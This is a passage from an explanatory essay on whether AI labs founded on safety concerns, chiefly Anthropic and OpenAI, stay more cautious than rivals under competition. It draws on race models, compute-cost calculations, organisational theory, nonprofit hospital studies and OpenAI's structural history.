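# Do AI labs founded on safety concerns stay different from their rivals?

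## What the question is and how it can be tested

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code on request. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models and later of ChatGPT, founded it at the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela is its president. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that about twelve other former OpenAI researchers had joined by June of that year, which may be why some accounts give a founding group larger than seven. Anthropic is the best-known safety-motivated spinoff, meaning an AI developer whose founders left or opposed an existing lab and gave the risks of AI as a main reason.

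Anthropic's founders presented the company mainly as a research project. When Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice president of research, OpenAI (2020) announced that he and a handful of colleagues planned something that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei said the founders wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who already shared a view of AI and its safety. Her brother summed up the bet as "scaling plus safety". The reasoning was that AI systems would grow more capable as developers made them larger, so people worried about the dangers should build large systems and study them, in an organisation that took every strategic decision with that aim in mind. These statements did not promise that the company would stay out of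 the market. When it announced its first $124 million from investors, Anthropic (2021) spoke of deploying its systems and expected to concentrate on research only "in the immediate term".

Accounts differ on why the seven left OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in the *Fortune* report *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, cites several former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said the group did not leave over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over selling products, which he had helped to do. He said the disagreement was about how to do it, and he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".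 These are the recollections of people with a stake in the story, and the founders may have had different mixtures of motives, so their reasons for leaving are harder to check than what the company did afterwards.

Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees and is now listed on the stock market. Nolan found people asking whether it had already betrayed its founding principles.

### Two claims about competition

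Sceptics hold that competition makes a cautious lab behave like the rest. Training a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest level of general capability at its date, is expensive. Amodei guessed in the 2024 interview that most frontier developers were then working at a scale of roughly $1 billion, and he thought the figure might pass $10 billion in 2026. This money has to come from investors and customers. A lab that holds back a finished model for months of extra testing has only its older model to sell in the meantime, and its engineers can leave for a rival. Formal models of technology races express this reasoning mathematically.

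Anthropic accepted part of the argument early on. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's strategy essay, warned that rapid progress could set off competitive races and lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. The company argued that it had to work at the frontier anyway, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety techniques work only on large models. By this reasoning, Anthropic cannot drop out of the race, or even fall far behind, without giving up much of the research it was founded to do.

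In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak found no discussion of this pull. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that anyone who claimed they would resist owed readers a proper justification. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that employees and prospective employees should treat Anthropic more like a normal frontier lab racing on capabilities than like an organisation that puts its safety mission first.

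Anthropic's answer is the race to the top, its claim that a careful and commercially successful lab will lead its rivals to compete on safety. Amodei explained the mechanism in the 2024 interview. Anthropic adopts a practice it considers more responsible, which helps it recruit or win over customers and the public. Rivals then copy the practice, some out of conviction and some to avoid looking like the irresponsible one. His example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Anthropic funded this work for three or four years without any commercial use for it. Job candidates liked it, and he told those who joined to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. Interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. Amodei considered the loss of this advantage good news, though it meant Anthropic needed a new way to lead.

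On this account, Anthropic has to keep its place in the market because rivals have little reason to imitate a failing lab. Critics cite its commercial growth as a sign that it is becoming like its rivals, but Anthropic sees that growth as a condition of its influence, so revenue figures alone cannot settle the argument. Matuschak also asked why competing labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. Recruiting and reputation are plausible reasons, but the only evidence for them in the interview is Amodei's word. Other companies might have set up interpretability teams anyway once the methods began to produce results.

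### Three ways for labs to become alike

An outsider compares two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, and finds that each tests a new model for four weeks before releasing it. At least three different histories could have led to this similarity.

Labs could become alike through downward convergence, in which the more cautious lab relaxes its practice. For example, a lab called Alder might cut its testing from eight weeks to four after customers left for the newer models of its rival, Birch. Labs could also become alike through upward convergence, in which the less cautious labs adopt the stricter practice. Birch might extend its testing from one week to four after several of its researchers moved to Alder. Or the change could have a common cause, an outside pressure such as a law or a government order that moves all labs the same way without any copying. Alder and Birch might both test for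 two weeks until a legislature makes four weeks compulsory, and then comply in the same month.

Suppose two labs both have a four-week rule. That would support the sceptics if the stricter lab had loosened its policy to match the other, Anthropic if the looser lab had tightened its policy, and neither if a common cause had led both labs to the same rule. Even a thorough comparison of current policies can't show which of these happened, because the policies would look the same in all three cases.

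Dates help because they show which lab moved, in which direction, and what had happened just before. But a lab that expects a law may change its practice a year ahead and look like a leader. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, illustrates the difficulty of interpreting dates. Amodei saw it as another instance of the race to the top, since Anthropic had already described Constitutional AI, its method of training a model against a written set of principles, in December 2022. The order of events fits his reading, but any company with a very large number of users might sooner or later write down what its product should do, whether or not a competitor had gone first. Amodei added that OpenAI's document contained ideas that Anthropic could adopt, so the influence may run both ways.

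The reasons labs give for changing a policy can explain some of what the dates of the changes don't, but labs have an interest in which reasons they give. A lab that loosens a rule would rather cite new evidence than lost sales, and a lab that tightens one will seldom credit a competitor. A reason is more informative when it is uncomfortable for the person who gives it. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted in the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan was shifting some of the blame to other companies, but he still named competition as a reason for his own company's change. The newsletter also cites an observation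 by GovAI, a research organisation, that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A single safety practice can therefore raise standards at other companies and later be loosened under competitive pressure.

The categories can also overlap. Amodei named both regulation and setting an example as ways to align the industry's incentives. If legislators wrote one of Anthropic's practices into law, every lab would adopt it because of the law, which is a common cause, but the legislators would have copied it from Anthropic. Telling imitation from a common cause therefore requires a separate timeline for each practice.

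### The gap between labs and the level they all reach

How much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals is a separate question from how careful the labs are overall, and people who argue about Anthropic often confuse the two. Anthropic could stay more careful than its rivals while every lab, including Anthropic, became less careful. It could also lose its lead because the others caught up.

The race to the top is a claim about the general standard across companies. Amodei said that it does not matter who wins as long as companies copy one another's good practices, and that the aim is to move the whole system into "a better equilibrium". By that measure, rivals catching up with Anthropic is a success, even though Anthropic is then no longer different in that respect. He claimed only a modest lasting difference for his company, which is that it tries to adopt good practices earlier and to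 pick them up faster when others invent them. This can be tested by checking whether Anthropic keeps appearing first with new practices as the old ones spread. If its rivals come first just as often, Anthropic is no longer distinctive, even if the general standard has risen.

Much of the harshest criticism is also about how responsibly the labs act, rather than how they compare with each other. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Even if he is right, Anthropic may still be more careful than OpenAI.

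A lab's level of safety is much harder to judge than the gap between it and a rival. Four weeks of testing might be ample for one model and far too little for a more capable successor, so a lab can keep its rules unchanged and still become less safe. It is also hard to know what would have happened without Anthropic. A 2023 profile in Vox framed the question as whether the company's work makes AI safer than it would otherwise have been or only makes AI more powerful sooner. Amodei called the decision to leave OpenAI and build a new lab a "clean experiment", but there is no second AI industry without Anthropic to compare with this one. Outsiders can observe a gap between two labs directly, but they have to infer Anthropic's effect on the rest of the industry.

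### What companies publish and what they do when it costs them

Most of what outsiders know about a lab's caution comes from the lab's own policies, test reports and statements of values, which are easy to write. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends costly signals to policymakers who want others to believe them. A costly signal is a pledge or action whose maker would suffer political, reputational or financial harm by backing down. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds the idea of fakeability, which is how hard it is to send a signal successfully without taking the action that goes with it.

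A statement of values is very easy to fake, while turning down a large contract is harder to fake because the company gives up the money. Published commitments lie somewhere between, and they bind a company only if outsiders can tell when it has broken them and can penalise it. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic recognised at least that outsiders need to be able to detect violations. It planned "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met, and it wanted an independent organisation to evaluate both the models and their safety.

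The best evidence of a lasting difference would be a practice that costs Anthropic money or slows its work, that its rivals decline to adopt, and that Anthropic keeps despite pressure to drop it.

Any test of whether a lab is different has to consider what its cautious practices cost, because caution is sometimes profitable. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, which lists the company's values, describes building reliable and secure systems as a collective responsibility and adds "and the market agrees". Where customers do want reliability and security, a lab with no particular concern about AI risk would provide them for profit. A bank that buys an AI system wants its data kept private, whatever the supplier's founders believed about AI risk when they started the company. This makes Anthropic's case slightly awkward, because the practices most likely to spread are the profitable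 ones, which are the weakest evidence that the company is different. Unprofitable practices are much better evidence, but rivals have little reason to copy them.

Rivals' refusal to adopt the practice matters because it rules out a legal duty or an ordinary industry habit as the explanation. If they refuse at first but adopt it later, the difference has disappeared, and the case becomes evidence of upward convergence.

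Anthropic was under little pressure in 2021, when it had no product and no customers to lose. By mid-2023, Vox reported, it had raised $1.45 billion, and a leaked pitch deck showed that it hoped to raise up to $5 billion over the next two years. A restriction that the company has kept throughout its later growth is therefore better evidence of a lasting difference from its rivals than one it observed in its first year.

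One early decision shows how hard the test is to apply. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The delay probably put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead with the public. Anthropic then began to deploy Claude, saying that the gap between its model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. A lab that had held back only to avoid speeding up the race would have done the same, but so would an ordinary company that saw a rival open up a large new market.

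## Why competition might make labs alike, and what might keep them different

Mathematical models of the race to build advanced AI make the sceptics' argument about competition precise enough to check. They also show how much the argument depends on its assumptions, especially about whether developers can see and respond to what their rivals are doing.

### The race to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level then affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s,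 so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 exposes everyone to a 30% chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e × n), and teams choose complete safety if µ/(e × n) is 1 or more. A large µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, so teams gain little by cutting safety.

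Setting µ at 1 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model of an AI race, enmity between teams always raises the danger. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much skill matters and how hostile the teams are.

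A disaster is the worst outcome for every team in this model, yet the teams still cut safety. That supports the sceptics, because it means that sincerely wanting to avoid catastrophe is not enough to keep a team careful. The model is less helpful on whether a careful team would stay careful among careless ones, because Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same values and varied only their capability. When each team knows only its own capability, the more capable teams choose more safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If real labs behave this way, Anthropic's caution should grow and shrink with its lead, whatever its founders believed.

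In the model, adding a lab can also increase the risk of disaster, which is a problem for anyone who starts one for the sake of safety. When µ and enmity are both 1 and the teams have no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The founders could reply that their team is more careful than the others or makes the others more careful, but the model doesn't allow for either possibility.

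### When two firms hold back

Teams in that model choose their level of safety once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, start from Amodei's September 2026 call to slow frontier development and ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

The state of their race at any moment is given by each firm's capability and a safety threshold, which stands for the progress of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) or for how well institutions have prepared. Each firm chooses its speed, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing), while the threshold advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow with the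 distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with a strategy they call pacing. A pacing leader that is not too far above the threshold stops, sometimes after racing a little further, and lets its rival catch up. The two firms then advance together at the speed of the safety threshold. Which strategy can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would cost a racing firm as much as the actual, changing one:

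- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that two level firms give up by slowing down together, and the upper cutoff is what one firm gives up by slowing down alone. A firm gives up less when both slow down because it benefits from the other's restraint. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing.

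In one illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will never slow down. If the leader slows down and then resumes racing, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. Two firms with identical interests could therefore end up racing or pacing depending on what each expects of the other.

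A joint slowdown would not show that any of the labs involved had unusual values, because ordinary profit-seeking firms would also slow down if they thought the danger was great enough. In this model, risk comes only from the more capable firm, so a leader can reduce it by pausing, while a follower that pauses only falls further behind. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument for working at the frontier, provided that the company gets ahead and then uses its lead to slow down.

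The firms in the basic model lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that if the firms also counted losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer conditions under which both always race. They do not model this case or the one closest to Anthropic's, in which only one firm counts those losses.

The two models give opposite results on whether information makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because they can work out how much safety they need to give up. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes the race more dangerous, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay between development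 and deployment is short enough. Outside evaluators who track a lab's internal models could shorten that delay. The results differ largely because knowledge of a rival's progress can support restraint only if a firm has time to react. Frontier labs release models repeatedly and can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point.

Firms in the newer model need no contract, because the prospect of a renewed race keeps them cooperating. Labs that want a firmer agreement face a legal obstacle. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) reports concern inside frontier labs that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Felstead argues that the fear of prosecution may deter cooperation even if it is mistaken.

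### What caution costs in computing power

Neither model estimates how far a particular safety practice sets a lab back, but an illustrative calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that two labs start level, that each uses five times as much computing power for training every year, and that a model's capability depends only on that computing power. If one lab then gives 10% of its computing power to safety work that adds nothing to capability, it trains with 90% of what its rival uses. The rival passed that level ln(1/0.9)/ln 5 years ago, which is about 24 days. A lab that gives up 30% is about 81 days behind.

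A three-month pause leaves the lab with the computing power its rival had three months earlier, which is about 67% of what the rival has now. This puts the lab as far behind as permanently giving up about a third of its computing power. These figures depend on how fast computing power grows. If it only doubled every year, giving up 10% would put the lab about 55 days behind, and a three-month pause would be equivalent to giving up about 16%. Faster growth therefore shortens the delay caused by giving a fixed share to safety, but increases the share of computing power lost to a pause.

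The lag stays constant only if the lab's income keeps pace with its rival's. Suppose the lab loses some sales because it is late, and can then afford to multiply its computing power by only 4.5 a year while its rival still multiplies its own by five. The lab that began 24 days behind is then 48 days behind after a year, 72 after two years and 96 after three, when it has about 66% of its rival's computing power. By then, a modest tax on training has put it further behind than a three-month pause would have. If customers leave faster as the lag grows, the lag grows even faster.

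Real labs depart from all of these assumptions. Better algorithms can make up for missing computing power, and some safety work improves the product. Customers might not notice a 24-day delay, in which case the compounding never starts.

The calculation still suggests that differences between labs should survive competition only if they put a lab at little disadvantage. A lab can keep a specialist research team or a few extra days of testing almost indefinitely. It would struggle to sustain a long pause that its rivals ignored, or to keep refusing a large group of customers. How much a rule holds a lab back can also change while the rule stays the same. Four weeks of testing is a small burden for a lab that releases a model once a year, but a heavy one if its rivals release every two months.

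### Pressures, origins and staff

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field come to resemble each other even when this does not make them more efficient. One reason is what they called coercive pressure, which comes from governments and others that an organisation depends on, such as large investors. For a safety-motivated spinoff, this pressure usually comes from a source it shares with its rivals, such as a government approval that every lab needs or a few investors they all rely on.

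Mimetic pressure is the tendency to copy an apparently successful organisation when nobody knows what works best. Safety testing for AI is new and uncertain, so spinoffs and their rivals are likely to copy each other. Rivals might borrow a spinoff's safety framework while the spinoff borrows their release schedule. DiMaggio and Powell's third source, normative pressure, comes from shared training and professional networks. Researchers who studied together and move between labs take their ideas of proper practice with them. A spinoff should therefore influence rivals that hire its former employees, and become more like the rivals it recruits from.

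Other theorists expect differences to last. Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period when they were founded. In a 2013 review of later research, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik described this as imprinting, in which an organisation takes on traits that reflect its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them after the surroundings change. They held that these periods can also occur after founding.

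If imprinting is strong, the practices Anthropic's founders set up in 2021 should outlast those the company added once it had products to sell, even if the older ones cost more. If cost matters more, the company should drop the most expensive practices first, so founding practices that have become expensive can be used to test the two predictions. But a stock market listing or a period of very rapid hiring could be a new sensitive period that imprints different practices.

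In a 1987 article, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes from its people. He described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition: people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, the organisations choose applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. The staff become more alike as a result. In AI, this cycle would sort people with different beliefs about AI risk into different organisations.

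Sorting could keep a spinoff different for a long time, but partly by making its rivals less careful. If the most worried researchers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, the gap between the companies widens even though the number of worried researchers in the industry stays the same. Sorting can also make a spinoff more like its rivals. A company that first attracted people who feared AI may, once it is rich and famous, attract people who want a good salary and interesting work. Testing this would take several years of data on who joins and who leaves.

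### Nonprofit hospitals with for-profit neighbours

There are too few frontier labs to compare those under heavy competition with those under little. The comparison is possible among American hospitals, because some nonprofits have many for-profit hospitals nearby and others have few.

Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, studied a California policy change that gave hospitals a stronger incentive to treat low-income patients on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more strongly to this incentive than other nonprofits did, and differences in financial constraints did not explain the gap. In the 2002 published version, Duggan concluded that nonprofits mimic for-profit hospitals when they actively compete with them.

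Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, examined which of 45 medical services hospitals offered. They used annual surveys of general hospitals outside rural areas from 1988 to 2005, with about 46,000 yearly records. They classed a market as high for-profit if for-profit hospitals had more than 15% of it, and low for-profit if those hospitals had less than 10%. They adjusted for hospital size, teaching status, local population and the number of competitors.

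Nonprofits in high for-profit markets were more likely than those in low for-profit markets to offer two relatively profitable services, open-heart surgery (by 4.8 percentage points) and MRI scans (by 5.8 points). They were less likely to offer two relatively unprofitable ones, HIV/AIDS treatment (by 5.9 points) and psychiatric emergency care (by 6.0 points). Home health care and skilled nursing were profitable from about 1993 to 1997. Nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours were more likely to provide them in those years and cut back on them more sharply afterwards. This looks like downward convergence, because the nonprofits adjusted while for-profit hospitals showed no systematic change with the make-up of their market.

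Horwitz and Nichols favour an explanation in which nonprofits can change their services without abandoning their purpose. For-profit hospitals attract the profitable patients, so a nearby nonprofit starts losing money on a mix of services that used to break even. To keep providing as much care as it can, it has to add profitable services and drop some unprofitable ones. Nonprofits' operating margins did not vary with the share of for-profit competitors, which fits this account. If AI labs work in a similar way, Anthropic could come to resemble its rivals even if its leaders' beliefs have not changed since 2021.

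The study's main weakness is that for-profit hospitals choose where to open, and they may choose places where patients already want profitable services. Horwitz and Nichols got similar results when they classified markets by their make-up in the first year on record, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Competition did not remove the difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals everywhere. Horwitz and Nichols (2011), in *Rural Hospital Ownership*, found that rural nonprofits with more for-profit competitors also shifted towards profitable services. But rural nonprofits as a group were still more likely than for-profit hospitals to offer unprofitable services, and responded less to changes in profitability.

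Other similarities between hospitals had little to do with imitation. In 1960 the average American nonprofit hospital had more than three times as many beds as the average for-profit one, and by 2000 it was only 32% larger. *The Convergence Between For-Profit and Nonprofit Hospitals in the United States* (2009) attributes the change partly to population growth, the spread of suburbs and increasing government intervention in health care, which affected both kinds of hospital.

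AI labs differ from these hospitals in several ways. Unlike a nonprofit hospital, Anthropic has shareholders who expect a return, so it may face stronger pressure to become like its rivals than the hospitals did. On the other hand, an AI disaster could ruin every lab at once, which gives AI companies a reason for mutual restraint that hospitals lack, since a hospital that closes its psychiatric emergency unit does not endanger the hospital across town. Hospitals also compete locally and can survive for decades with older equipment, while frontier labs sell worldwide and an old model can lose its customers within months.

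### Whether safety can pay

The Californian hospitals responded to whatever the state rewarded. If customers, job applicants and courts reward safety, competition should push AI labs towards it. Felstead accepts that labs may have a profit motive to make AI safe where the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition can distort the calculation.

Trust is valuable when buyers cannot judge a product for themselves. According to Horwitz and Nichols, many economists explain the survival of nonprofit hospitals this way, since patients know much less than doctors about the quality of their care. A company that buys an AI system is in a similar position and may pay more to a supplier with a reputation for caution. But in a model by the economist Richard Hirth, some profit-seekers take on nonprofit status, so patients can rely on that status less. An AI company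 can adopt the language of safety even more easily than a profit-seeker can become a nonprofit.

Customers also pay mainly for protection they receive themselves, such as the privacy of their data. If a lab reduces the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, its customers benefit no more than those of a careless rival. Customers therefore have little reason to pay extra for this kind of safety, and the market is likely to supply too little of it.

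Recruitment may also give labs a reason to work on catastrophic risk, because some researchers care about it for its own sake and will choose an employer on those grounds. A lab that attracts scarce talent with its safety work recovers part of the cost. However, Amodei himself says of interpretability that this advantage fades once rivals set up similar teams. Legal liability gives every lab a reason to prevent harm it expects to pay for. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

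Even where safety is profitable, it may not keep labs different, because profitable practices tend to spread. For a difference to last, customers would have to want different amounts of safety. A hospital or a bank might pay for a more cautious supplier, while other buyers choose the fastest or cheapest model. Anthropic could then stay more careful than its rivals for the same reason that some carmakers build safer cars, and its founders' beliefs would matter mainly because they led it to that part of the market early.

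## Three other labs founded on risk concerns: OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

At least three other labs count as safety-motivated spinoffs. OpenAI began in 2015, partly as an answer to Google. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023 after falling out with the company. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder and its longtime chief scientist, left and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024.

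Three cases can prove very little. If half of all young technology companies abandoned their founding purpose for ordinary reasons, all three companies in a random sample would do so one time in eight. These three labs are not independent, since they share founders and both later labs reacted to OpenAI. They also differ in age, size and ownership, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of competition. They are more useful for seeing how a founding purpose can weaken and whether anyone could have stopped it.

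### OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. That December OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The text of the announcement reposted that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) included the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The copy on OpenAI's website is still dated 2015 but no longer includes the word "safely", which may be an editing slip.

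In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI here means, roughly, an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

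In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is a promise of low enmity towards one kind of rival, so it could do a lot of good if rivals believed and returned it. They had little reason to believe it, because OpenAI would decide for itself which projects counted as value-aligned and how close they were to building AGI, and the Charter did not assign any outsider to check.

OpenAI left the promise out of a new statement of principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. Altman defended the new approach by arguing that AGI tempts people to seize control of it, so developers should share the technology widely and let nobody hold it alone. OpenAI also said it expected to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going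 further. Desmarais's reading may go too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact. But a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise when OpenAI's newer statement omits it.

OpenAI made its first big structural change in 2019, when it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it made the change because it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and no existing legal structure let it raise the money while serving its mission. It later said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

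Critics said a cap this high barely limited investors' returns, since someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion. Musk asked in 2023 how a nonprofit to which he said he had donated about $100 million, more than twice the amount OpenAI says he gave, had become a for-profit company worth $30 billion. But OpenAI did need the money. Every frontier lab faces the same computing costs, so this step looks more like a response to a shared pressure than imitation of other labs.

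In a 2023 essay on its plans for AGI, OpenAI still cited both the Charter clause and the profit cap as safeguards on its incentives. The cap was meant to give the company less reason to chase unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. At the same time, OpenAI was growing more dependent on one investor, Microsoft. Fortune (2023) described a deal under which OpenAI was in effect lending itself to Microsoft until Microsoft had recouped more than its investment.

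### The pledge to superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023, not of what it would have later. If that compute was enough for one year's work and OpenAI's use grew fivefold in each following year, total use over four years would be 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 times the first year's. The pledge, a fifth of the first year's compute, would be about 0.13% of that total. The team would use a fifth of the company's compute in the first year if OpenAI delivered the whole amount then, but only 0.16% of the fourth year's compute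 if it waited until that year.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team which schedule OpenAI had in mind. About six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. The team depended on ordinary quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. It published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

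Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They preferred rigorous testing of models under development to theoretical work on future ones. That preference is defensible, but it doesn't explain why the team hadn't received the compute it was promised. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

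All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had shares they feared losing. Most said the team's trouble got worse after November 2023, when the nonprofit's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and then had to take him back within days. If so, the team suffered partly because its leader had lost an internal fight. But one source said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean OpenAI never treated the pledge as binding.

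Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, at least at first, so the collapse of OpenAI's safety team strengthened another lab. Schneider's theory predicts this kind of sorting.

### The 2025 conversion

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. Investors had leverage because SoftBank could sharply cut its planned investment if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. Former employees and others objected in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, that the plan would remove the safeguards that put the mission ahead of profit. After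 talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the conversion that October.

OpenAI dropped its profit cap, which it had presented two years earlier as protection against reckless deployment. Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is good evidence for the sceptics, because OpenAI's own chief executive gave the number of competitors as a reason for dropping a restraint.

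The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. A committee of the foundation can halt a release. Critics replied that largely the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company. The company still had stronger formal protection for safety than an ordinary public benefit corporation, but that protection depends on the directors' willingness to use it.

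The nonprofit also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings year by year and found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. It gave the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the deletion to the restructuring. The terms agreed with the attorneys general matter more than this deletion because they give specific people specific powers over safety.

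### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

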